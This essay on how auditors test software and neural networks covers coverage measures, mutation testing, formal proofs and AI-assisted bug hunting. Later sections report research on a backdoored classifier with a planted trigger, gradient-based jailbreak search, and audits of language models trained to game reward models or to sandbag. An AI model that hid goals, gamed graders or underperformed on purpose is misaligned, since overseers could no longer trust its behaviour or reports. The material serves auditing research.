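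Evaluations also work where nobody can write a specification. A person can often recognize a misleading summary without being able to define one in general, but a proof requires an exact statement of what to prove.

Finally, evaluations are easy to repeat, at least when the grading is automatic. This matters because developers update their models often and need to test each new version. Suppose the old chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 independent questions correctly and the new one answers 880. If the evaluators compare only the totals, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from −4.7 to +0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing the versions question by question. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the interval is −3.2 to −0.8 points, and the new version is very probably worse on questions of this kind. The developers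 can also examine the 30 answers that went from right to wrong. The comparison will soon stop being useful if the developers don't keep the questions out of the next model's training data.

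## Measuring how much of a network has been tested

A behavioral evaluation measures how many answers were right, but not how much of the network's behavior the prompts exercised. Code coverage doesn't help, since nearly any input runs all of a network's code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run all the code of every network.

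Some large language models, called mixture-of-experts models, are a partial exception. Each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token (usually a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. An auditor could list the experts that never ran, but the list would soon be empty. If each token goes to 8 of 128 experts at random, there is a 99.97 percent chance that 200 tokens, less than a page of text, will use every expert in a layer. Real routing is less even, so some experts may stay unused for longer.

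### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and usually outputs zero if the result is negative. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

This network of four neurons calculates the price of a parcel from two inputs, its weight in whole kilograms and whether it goes by express (1 for yes, 0 for no):

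```
n1 = max(0, weight - 20)
n2 = max(0, weight - 21)
n3 = max(0, 2 * express)
n4 = max(0, 2 * express - 1)
price = 5 + 10 * (n1 - n2) + 10 * (n3 - n4)
```

The difference n1 − n2 is 1 for parcels over 20 kg and 0 for all others. Similarly, n3 − n4 is 1 only for express parcels. With a threshold of zero, coverage develops like this:

| Parcel | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | Neuron coverage so far | Price | Right price |
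|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg, ordinary | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 10 kg, express | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| 25 kg, express | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 25 | 15 |

Two tests reach full coverage and both pass, but the network charges twice for parcels that are both heavy and express. A tester guided by neuron coverage has no reason to try such a parcel, because it activates no new neuron. Code coverage of the ordinary parcel program wouldn't require this test either, but a reader of that program can see the word `or` between the two conditions.

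The result also depends on the threshold. If a neuron has to exceed 1 to count, n4 never counts, and no set of parcels can raise coverage above 75 percent.

Neuron coverage responds to variety in the inputs. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 46.

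They also used the measure to generate tests. Their tool starts with an image that several networks classify the same way. It then alters the image step by step, trying to activate an unused neuron as well, until one network disagrees with the others. The disagreement serves as the oracle, as in differential testing. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

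This search has an advantage over the fuzzing of FFmpeg, where the fuzzer didn't count a frame with more slices as progress. A network's outputs usually change gradually with its inputs, so the tool can calculate which small change brings a neuron closer to its threshold. Reaching 100 percent neuron coverage is a poor indication that testing is complete, because the tool did it on a laptop in between 7 seconds and a little over 3 minutes. For some networks, that figure excluded layers whose neurons were very hard to activate.

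### Sections and pairs of neurons

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a finer measure. It records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into equal sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. If the heaviest parcel in training weighed 40 kg, n1 ranged from 0 to 20. With ten sections, the first two parcels in the table reach only the sections containing 0 and 5, so coverage of this neuron is 20 percent. A 45 kg parcel would give n1 an output of 25, outside the range seen in training, and *DeepGauge* counts such cases separately. But a tester could reach every attainable section with ordinary parcels of all weights and light express parcels, and never try a heavy express parcel.

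In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion, to pairs of neurons in neighboring layers. They treat the earlier neuron like a condition and the later one like a decision. In the version closest to MC/DC, two inputs cover a pair if changing from one input to the other switches both neurons between active and inactive but doesn't switch any other neuron in the earlier layer. In one of their examples, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) switches off the first neuron of the second layer and the first neuron of the third. The other two neurons in the second layer don't switch, so the two inputs cover that pair.

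This criterion is much harder to satisfy. Two layers of 4,096 neurons form 16.8 million pairs, and there may be no input that switches one neuron alone. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the criterion manageable by applying it to groups of neurons. The standard test images for five networks still covered only 6 to 44 percent of the pairs, compared with 68 to 100 percent for simple neuron coverage with a threshold of zero.

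### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

Ma and colleagues supported their measures with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Adding adversarial images to a test set raised its coverage, and they concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. But this doesn't show that testers will find more errors if they raise coverage in other ways.

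Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the search for adversarial examples probably explains the reported successes. These examples occur almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the measures define, while natural images are sparse. A tool that alters images to fool a network will therefore find errors whether or not it also measures coverage.

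In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of generating tests to increase neuron coverage. They modified two standard attack methods to reward activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with attack success in only 2 of their 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call the measure useless.

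Usman and colleagues asked whether the measures at least respond when a test set gets better. They compared 14 measures, counting different settings separately, on networks that read handwritten digits:

| Change to the test set | Measures that rose |
|---|---|
| Images of ten different digits instead of one | 11 of 14 |
| Adversarial images replace up to 10% of the ordinary ones | 10 of 14 |
| Images with a hidden trigger replace up to 10% | 5 of 14 |

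The first row gives one reason to measure coverage. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96 and 97 percent whether the test set contained one digit or ten, so you could not have told from the score alone how narrow the one-digit set was.

The trigger in the last row was a small white square in the corner of the image. Usman and colleagues added it to 600 of the 60,000 training images to train the network to read any digit with the square as a 7. No version of simple neuron coverage or of MC/DC distinguished the test sets that included images with the square from the one that didn't. Most of the measures that did are based on sections of a neuron's output range or on outputs beyond it.

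### Layers, paths and language models

One response to these results was to measure whole layers. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed a criterion in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how they vary together. It needs no threshold, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show the drawbacks of this approach in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

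Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another, so the variance is 100. If a tester adds two tests with outputs 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, so the larger test set has lower coverage. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the final value is 62.5, while the opposite order gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test images, the lowest result was up to 10.4 percent below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to work out what share of the work remains.

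Xie, Li and colleagues (*NPC*, 2022) looked for something closer to a path through a program. They trace each of the network's answers backward, estimate how much each neuron contributed, and treat the most important neurons in each layer as a path. When they blocked the neurons on these paths, the network's answers changed in 98.9 percent of cases on average, so the paths matter to its decisions. Their measures also responded to natural errors as well as adversarial ones. However, they build the map of paths from the training data, which an outside auditor often can't get, and a path is still a list of neurons rather than a rule that somebody could check.

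For large language models, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports clear differences in neuron coverage between normal prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and suggests using these differences to detect attacks as they happen. That could be valuable, but recognizing an unusual prompt doesn't measure how much of a model's behavior the tests have reached. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (October 2026) found that the traditional criteria help in some cases and offer little benefit in others. It recommends them only as a supplement to other methods, and some require too much computation for models with so many parameters.

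### What counts as a mutant of a network

Mutation testing could show whether an evaluation detects faults, without requiring a definition of coverage. A tester can make a mutant by changing a trained network's weights, or by changing the training data or program and retraining. Both are less simple than mutating ordinary code, for example by replacing `+` with `-`.

Changing a single weight among billions will rarely affect an answer. Nobody writes weights by hand, so such a change also doesn't resemble a mistake a developer would make. Developers make mistakes in the data and the training program, such as mislabeling images or choosing a bad setting. But seeing the effect of such a mistake requires training the network again, which changes nearly all of its weights. Even without a deliberate fault, two training runs that start from different random numbers usually produce different networks.

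A tester therefore has to train both versions several times. Suppose five copies of the original answer between 97.8 and 98.3 percent of the test questions correctly, and five copies of the mutant between 97.6 and 98.2 percent. Individual answers will differ, but chance could explain the difference in scores, so the test set hasn't detected the mutant. An undetected mutant of a program points to a particular missing test, while an undetected mutant of a network shows only that the test set as a whole wasn't sensitive enough. For a large language model, training dozens of mutants several times each would be far too expensive.

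The method works for small networks. Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes, to make 101 mutants of an image classifier. The standard test images detected 44 of them. Slightly altered versions of those images, with the alterations chosen so that the original network's answers didn't change, detected 46.

A planted behavior is easier to interpret because the tester knows exactly what fault the tests should reveal. Usman and colleagues trained a network to read any digit with a white square as a 7. It classified 98.6 percent of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 10.4 percent of images with the square, roughly the share that were actually sevens. The ordinary test set would not have revealed this fault.

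### Tests that need no view inside

Metamorphic tests work on neural networks with little change, because they compare outputs and don't depend on a system's internals. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that apply these tests to driving networks. DeepTest applies changes such as rotation to road images, and DeepRoad adds rain or snow. The correct steering angle should stay nearly the same, so a large change in the angle the network predicts suggests an error, even if nobody has recorded the right angle.

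Checklists organize such tests by ability. For a shop's chatbot, the abilities might include understanding dates, names and negation, and the tester writes several kinds of test for each. With a 30-day return period, tests for dates could look like this:

| Kind of test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case | A return after 5 days | Accepted |
| Change that shouldn't matter | The same question with a typing mistake | Still accepted |
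| Change that should matter | 50 days instead of 5 | Refused |

The tester can then report which abilities the tests covered. A list of abilities is easier to understand than a percentage of neurons, but it includes only those that somebody thought of. A pass is also weaker evidence about similar cases than it would be for a program whose code shows that it treats them alike. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, notes that an autonomous vehicle may handle a complicated intersection and still fail at a simpler one, so the easy tests are still needed after it passes the hardest ones.

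### Certifying a learned component

Aircraft certification needs a replacement for MC/DC when part of the software is a neural network. Usman and colleagues expected certification procedures to adopt measures such as neuron coverage, because these resemble familiar coverage measures. One of their networks uses a runway image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the center line. Its test images, which came from a simulator, reached only 68 percent neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues took this as a sign that the images might not have tested the network sufficiently.

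In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency bases coverage on operating conditions instead of neurons. It asks developers to define the conditions in which the component must work, and to show that the training and test data are complete and representative for those conditions. For a runway camera, the conditions might include the light, the weather and the markings on the ground.

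In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) doubt that in most fields anyone can show that an image collection is representative. Developers usually choose categories, such as "red cars on sunny days", and fill each with whatever images they can find. Even if the number in each category is right, the images may differ from real-world ones in ways nobody controlled for, such as camera angle. Collecting more images in the same way doesn't remove this bias.

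Goldman and Tsotsos also point out that a camera could take at least 10^400 different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. But the limit that tests without a failure place on the failure rate depends on the size of a random sample, not on how many images exist. The difficulty is drawing the sample at random. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that this is sometimes possible, for example by using every X-ray from one hospital over a year, but the result applies only to that hospital and only while its X-rays stay similar.

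In September 2026, Sifakis concluded that AI systems have "no meaningful coverage criteria" for measuring how much of the relevant behavior has been tested. His conclusion covers self-driving cars and language models, which can be asked questions that vary in meaning as well as wording. Car manufacturers often cite simulated miles, but mileage doesn't show which combinations of road layout, traffic and weather occurred. Sifakis thinks explicit knowledge of roads and traffic rules could help generate better scenarios, though he calls this a research direction and not a proven solution.

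### Looking for a unit to count

A coverage percentage is calculated from a list of things to cover. For a program, that list comes from the source code, and two auditors who count its branches by the same rules will get the same number. A neural network has no agreed unit of behavior to list. Its neurons are easy to count, but their outputs are continuous, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as covered, or divide its output range into sections, and the percentage depends on that choice.

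Researchers have recently tried to count features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a long list. People or language models then try to name a feature, such as "refunds", from the texts that activate it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) treats each feature as a small capability and compares benchmarks by the features their questions activate. If many questions activate the same features, the benchmark is probably repetitive.

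*Less is Enough* (2026) uses features to find gaps in a collection of texts. Suppose an auditor considers 500 features relevant to refunds and the test prompts activate 430 of them. Feature coverage is 86 percent, and the auditor can examine the 70 inactive features. If one of them responds to gifts that arrived broken, the auditor knows to write prompts about broken gifts next. The auditor could seldom learn this from a list of inactive neurons.

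The paper calls its coverage measure exact in the sense that it correctly records which features on the list were active, but the list itself may be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers must judge autoencoders indirectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes comparing autoencoders with versions in which important parts are random and never trained. If such a version scores about as well, a high score is not evidence that the features describe how the model works. A different autoencoder may also produce a different list, which would change the coverage percentage for the same prompts.

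Even a perfect list of features would not have exposed the fault in the parcel network, because the price is wrong only when a parcel is both heavy and express. "Heavy" and "express" would be reasonable features to list, and the first two tests cover both, but not together. Testing every pair from a list of 16,000 features would mean covering about 128 million pairs.

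## What source code and network weights add to an audit

Coverage measures use little of what an auditor can see inside a system. With the source code, an auditor can also test a function on its own, calculate which inputs make it fail, and sometimes prove that no input does. With a network's weights, an auditor can search for failing inputs more efficiently and read or change the network's intermediate results.

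### Testing one function alone

FFmpeg's faulty function takes only a table entry and a slice number as input. A tester can try all 65,536 slice numbers on an empty position in well under a second and find that only 65535 fails. Nobody could test the whole decoder this way, because the number of possible one-megabyte files has about 2.4 million digits.

The failure at 65535 matters only if the rest of the decoder can pass that number to the function, which it could before the repair but can't now. So a tester who isolates a function also has to find out what other functions pass to it. A program of a million lines with 50 lines per function has 20,000 functions. If it takes half an hour to work out what each one may receive and should return, the work takes 10,000 hours, or five years for one person. Checking untested code is also limited by the time it takes, because a coverage report lists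 the unexecuted lines exactly but somebody still has to read them.

Many functions can't run alone because they need a database or another server. Testers replace these with simple stand-ins, called mocks, that return whatever the tester expects from the real component. If that expectation is wrong, the test passes anyway. In the third attempt at pgrust, where the pieces didn't fit together, each piece could have passed its own tests with mocks based on the same wrong assumption as the piece itself.

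A tester can also run a single neuron or layer of a neural network on chosen inputs, but nobody has specified the correct output. Testing parts separately is more useful for the ordinary software around the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that an auditor with only black-box access can't study a system's input and output filters separately from its model. For example, if a chatbot doesn't give a poison recipe, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if another company uses the same model without the filter.

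### Calculating an input that fails

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. At each decision, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. A solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then searches for an input that breaks a rule. For the parcel function with a coupon worth 12 euros, the tool would find four paths:

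| Condition for taking the path | Price |
|---|---|
| (weight > 20 or express) and coupon | 3 |
| (weight > 20 or express) and no coupon | 15 |
| weight ≤ 20, not express, coupon | −7 |
| weight ≤ 20, not express, no coupon | 5 |

To check the rule that a price is never negative, the solver only has to find values that satisfy the third condition, such as those for a 1 kg ordinary parcel with a coupon. The table covers every possible weight, so the tester also learns that no other kind of parcel has a negative price.

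The method finds FFmpeg's fault just as easily when the tester applies it to the function alone. The rule that an empty position belongs to no slice fails when `s` is 65535, and the solver finds that value in one step.

In the whole decoder, the slice number reaches 65535 only after the decoder has processed 65,536 slices in one frame. If the decoder made one independent two-way decision per slice, there would be 2^65,536 paths, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Tools usually limit how many times they follow a loop, and a limit of 100 repetitions would miss this fault. Solvers also have trouble with encryption and some checksums, which are designed to be hard to reverse.

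Symbolic execution also works on very small neural networks. Each of the four neurons in the parcel network is either zero or positive, which gives at most 16 combinations. Within each combination the price is a simple sum, so a tool could check them all and find that heavy express parcels cost 25 euros instead of 15. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations, so 300 neurons can have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

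### Proving a claim about every input

A formal proof derives a claim about a program from exact definitions, in steps that a computer can check. It can avoid the explosion of paths by dealing with one part of the program at a time. For the repaired version of FFmpeg, part of such a proof might go like this:

1. The decoder rejects any slice number of 65535 or above, so the function never receives a number higher than 65534.
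2. The table entry for an empty position is 65535.
3. No number up to 65534 equals 65535, so the function returns false for every empty position.

The first step concerns only the code that calls the function, and the third concerns only the function itself. Before the repair, the proof would have failed at the first step, because nothing limited the slice counter. A complete proof would also have to show that no other code overwrites the table by mistake, which C allows. Details like this make proofs about real programs very long.

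The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At the same rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years.

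Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this. A model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine thoroughly.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Kleppmann's prediction came true within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library already had fuzz tests, which start at particular entry points. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of these tests into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, which the proof checker Rocq checked.

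EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could support the same claim. But it holds only under certain conditions:

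| Condition | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| The program uses a single thread | Faults that depend on the order of simultaneous operations |
| It is one self-contained file | Faults in libraries that a program loads while running |
| It runs on a RISC-V processor | The versions compiled for other processors |
| Linux and the hardware behave as the model assumes | Hardware defects and mistakes in the model |
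| It has a fixed memory budget | What happens with a different amount of memory |
| It starts at one of the 239 entry points | Code that those entry points never call |
| Failure means a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong answers that look normal |

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. That is roughly 600,000 lines for each compiled program of 18,000 instructions, which is far smaller than a program with a million lines of source code. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that made libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write past the end of a buffer. In such cases the proof applies only to the repaired version. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude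 could not prove safe, so the 123 libraries aren't a random sample of open-source software.

Proofs can also cover much more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents from Google DeepMind to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code. They are about 6.5 million lines long, but a person has to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions, which an auditor could read in 130 hours at 200 lines an hour.

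### Faults at the edges of verified systems

A proof can be valid even though the statement it proves is wrong or incomplete. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, found a mistake in the formal specification of libcrux, a verified library. Part of the specification for ML-KEM, a standard method for exchanging encryption keys, had been wrong since the specification's first version in August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification would have exposed the mistake, but a settings file made the proof tool accept that part without checking it. The library's status page still listed it as fully verified.

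Faults can also lie in software that the proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that was written and verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof didn't cover.

A third problem is that people overestimate what has been proved. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of its virtual processor SP1 Hypercube. Gunton later examined the result and found strong security properties for certain parts, some known limitations, and some previously unknown gaps.

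Tests can reveal mistakes like these because they run the real system. In the project with Theorem, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python programs behave. OpenNET reports that the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and differed in about 850. All the differences were known special cases, but the proof alone would not have shown how many there were.

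Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing its assumptions. They work for a company that sells this service, but the libcrux case supports their conclusion. If a language model writes the program, its formal description and the claim to prove, it can leave the same thing out of all three. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many things when they call software formally verified. An auditor should therefore read the exact claim, search the proof for steps that the checker accepted without proof, and confirm that the verified file is the one users get.

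### AI models that read source code

Most large programs have no formal proof, but an auditor can now have AI models read all of their code. Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure to search for security faults with Claude Mythos Preview:

1. They gave the model the source code and a running copy of the program, isolated from the internet.
2. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting fault. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet a 5.
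3. They started a separate agent for each file, beginning with the highest ratings, with little more instruction than to find a vulnerability.
4. Each agent read the code, formed a suspicion and ran the program to check it.
5. Another agent judged whether each reported fault was real and important.

These are the costs and results for two projects:

| Project | Runs | Cost | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
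| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 1,000 | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, the most serious of them 27 years old |
| FFmpeg | Several hundred | About $10,000 | The 16-year-old slice-number fault and several other important vulnerabilities |

The run that found the 27-year-old fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

The OpenBSD fault shows why reading source code can find faults that random inputs miss. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD would crash if a reported range started both before a gap and after the highest byte received so far. A range could meet both conditions, even though the gap comes before the highest byte, because byte positions are 32-bit numbers that start again from zero, like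 the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two positions came first by taking the shorter way round. On a clock, 8 comes five hours before 1 and also five hours after 3. So if the gap starts at 1 and the highest byte is at 3, a range that starts at 8 meets both conditions.

If the two positions are 1,000 bytes apart, only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starting points cause the crash. A tester who picks starting points at random has about a 1 in 4 million chance of triggering it on each attempt. Someone reading the code can work out a starting point that causes the crash from the comparison, but only if they notice that the comparison is wrong for distant positions.

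A search like this doesn't show that no faults remain, however many it finds. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in projects that had been fuzzed for years. Carlini and colleagues later compared the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview produced 595. An auditor who had relied on Opus 4.6 would have missed more than half of the crashes that Mythos Preview found in the same code.

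Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. If one search finds 30 faults and another finds 20, with 10 in common, the second found a third of the first one's faults. If it also found a third of all faults, its 20 imply a total of about 60. Together the searches found 40 different faults, so about 20 remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both searches tend to miss the same hard-to-find faults.

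Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory faults, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. No such tool exists for logic bugs, where the program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding these bugs with language models and reports that the simplest methods worked best. Someone still has to decide whether each suspected bug breaks a rule.

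AI searches report possible vulnerabilities faster than people can review and fix them. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 in 281 open-source projects by May 22, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 91 percent, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. An auditor who receives the results of an AI search should ask how many reports still need to be reviewed or fixed.

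### What an auditor can do with a network's weights

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit of an AI model to judging software without being able to read or change its source code. The comparison is useful, but an auditor can't read weights the way they would read source code. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how each step of the model's computation affects the next, and change any of the values passed between steps.

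An auditor can use the weights for gradient search. The gradient measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose an auditor of the parcel network is looking for a price above 15 euros, the most any parcel should cost. An ordinary 25 kg parcel costs exactly 15. If the auditor raises the input for express delivery from 0 to 0.1, n3 rises to 0.2 while n4 stays at zero, so the price rises by 10 × 0.2 to 17. The search continues in that direction and soon reaches a heavy express parcel priced at 25 euros. The earlier tests did not include such a parcel, even though they reached full neuron coverage.

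The same search fails if it starts from a 10 kg express parcel. Changing the weight to 10.1 or 9.9 kg does not change the price, so the gradient is zero and does not show that a parcel over 20 kg would cost more. So a search may find nothing only because it started in the wrong place.

Text adds a difficulty because an auditor can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Tools for language models use the gradient to pick promising replacements for parts of a prompt, try them, and keep those that make a forbidden answer more likely. Casper and colleagues consider such attacks more efficient than black-box ones and more reliable at finding unusual failures. With the weights, an auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly. Doing so tests more possibilities, but some of the altered states may not result from any prompt a user could type.

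A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. An auditor might collect 500 true and 500 false answers from a chatbot, record the network's activations for each, and train a probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain information about whether an answer is true. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something else that differed between the two groups, such as the length of the answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information inside a network.

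An auditor can test whether a network uses a value it computes by changing that value and checking the output. In the parcel network, a 25 kg ordinary parcel gives n1 = 5 and n2 = 4, and the price is 15 euros. If the auditor sets n2 to zero, the price rises to 55 euros, so n2 keeps the surcharge from growing with every extra kilogram. This is like deleting a line from a program to see what stops working. In a large network, the result can mislead because other neurons may compensate for the change, or because the change may put the network in a state that never occurs in use.

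Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. It can bring out abilities that the model has but doesn't show, such as when its developer trained it to refuse certain tasks. If a model fails at a task but does it well after fine-tuning on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs thousands of examples, the fine-tuning may have taught it the task, and the auditor should check whether a similar model without the suspected ability improves just as much.

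### How much access an auditor needs

In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about the code that runs a network, which is short and contains almost none of the network's decisions, but the argument doesn't apply to the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights.

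*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. A system's response to a query is definitely its own behavior, while other evidence is less conclusive. Black-box audits also cost less, protect trade secrets, and still work after the developer changes how it trains the model. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits aren't always sufficient. For example, they don't show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

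The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because one describes the minimum access for an audit and the other describes the access a rigorous audit needs. Cen and Alur's point about conclusive evidence suggests a way to combine the two kinds of access. If a probe indicates that a chatbot internally represents an answer as false, the auditor should look for a conversation in which the chatbot misleads someone.

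In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of access to a model's weights and training data. They trained a language model with the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were wrong. One grader flaw was supposedly to rate recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

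This is good evidence that more access can help, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behavior, and searches of the training data. That data contained documents describing the graders' flaws, which made the search easier than it would be for a goal nobody had written down. Only one team worked without the extra access, so its failure may also have been due to chance or a lack of skill.

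The evidence from later audits is mixed. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used other models to write varied prompts, although tools for examining the internals helped in some cases. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent.

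*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studies models that underperform on purpose. One team trained such models, and another tried to tell them apart from ordinary ones but could not do so reliably. Probes were promising but sometimes reacted to harmless differences. Fine-tuning on a single correct example consistently restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

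Anthropic has complete access to its own models, but its interpretability team still considers a full account of how they work difficult to achieve. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and that the company already uses tools that do this to monitor its models in production. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

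### Whether explicit code is more testable

Source code is most useful to an auditor because it allows them to rule out failures on inputs that nobody has tried. Trying all 65,536 slice numbers, solving for a failing value and proving a claim all depend on seeing which decision the program makes and on what values. Source code also allows a reader to check a repair, such as by seeing that the check FFmpeg's developers added covers every slice number that could cause the failure. When a developer trains a language model to refuse a dangerous request, nobody can confirm in the same way that it will also refuse every rewording.

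The best counterargument is that a very large program is also opaque in practice. At 200 lines an hour, one person needs two and a half years to read a million lines, and by then the program has changed. Anyone could read FFmpeg's code, but its vulnerability remained for 16 years. The c2rust translation of PostgreSQL was also explicit code, but it was very hard to change. On this view, auditors know a large program mainly through its tests, just as they know a network through its evaluations.

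The search of FFmpeg supports the first argument. The fault went unfound for 16 years because reading the code carefully enough took so much effort, and a model then found it in a search that cost about $10,000. One value and a short chain of reasoning were enough to explain the failure completely. Similar effort hasn't produced a complete explanation of large networks. Anthropic's researchers have all the weights and years of experience, and still can't fully account for what a model will do.

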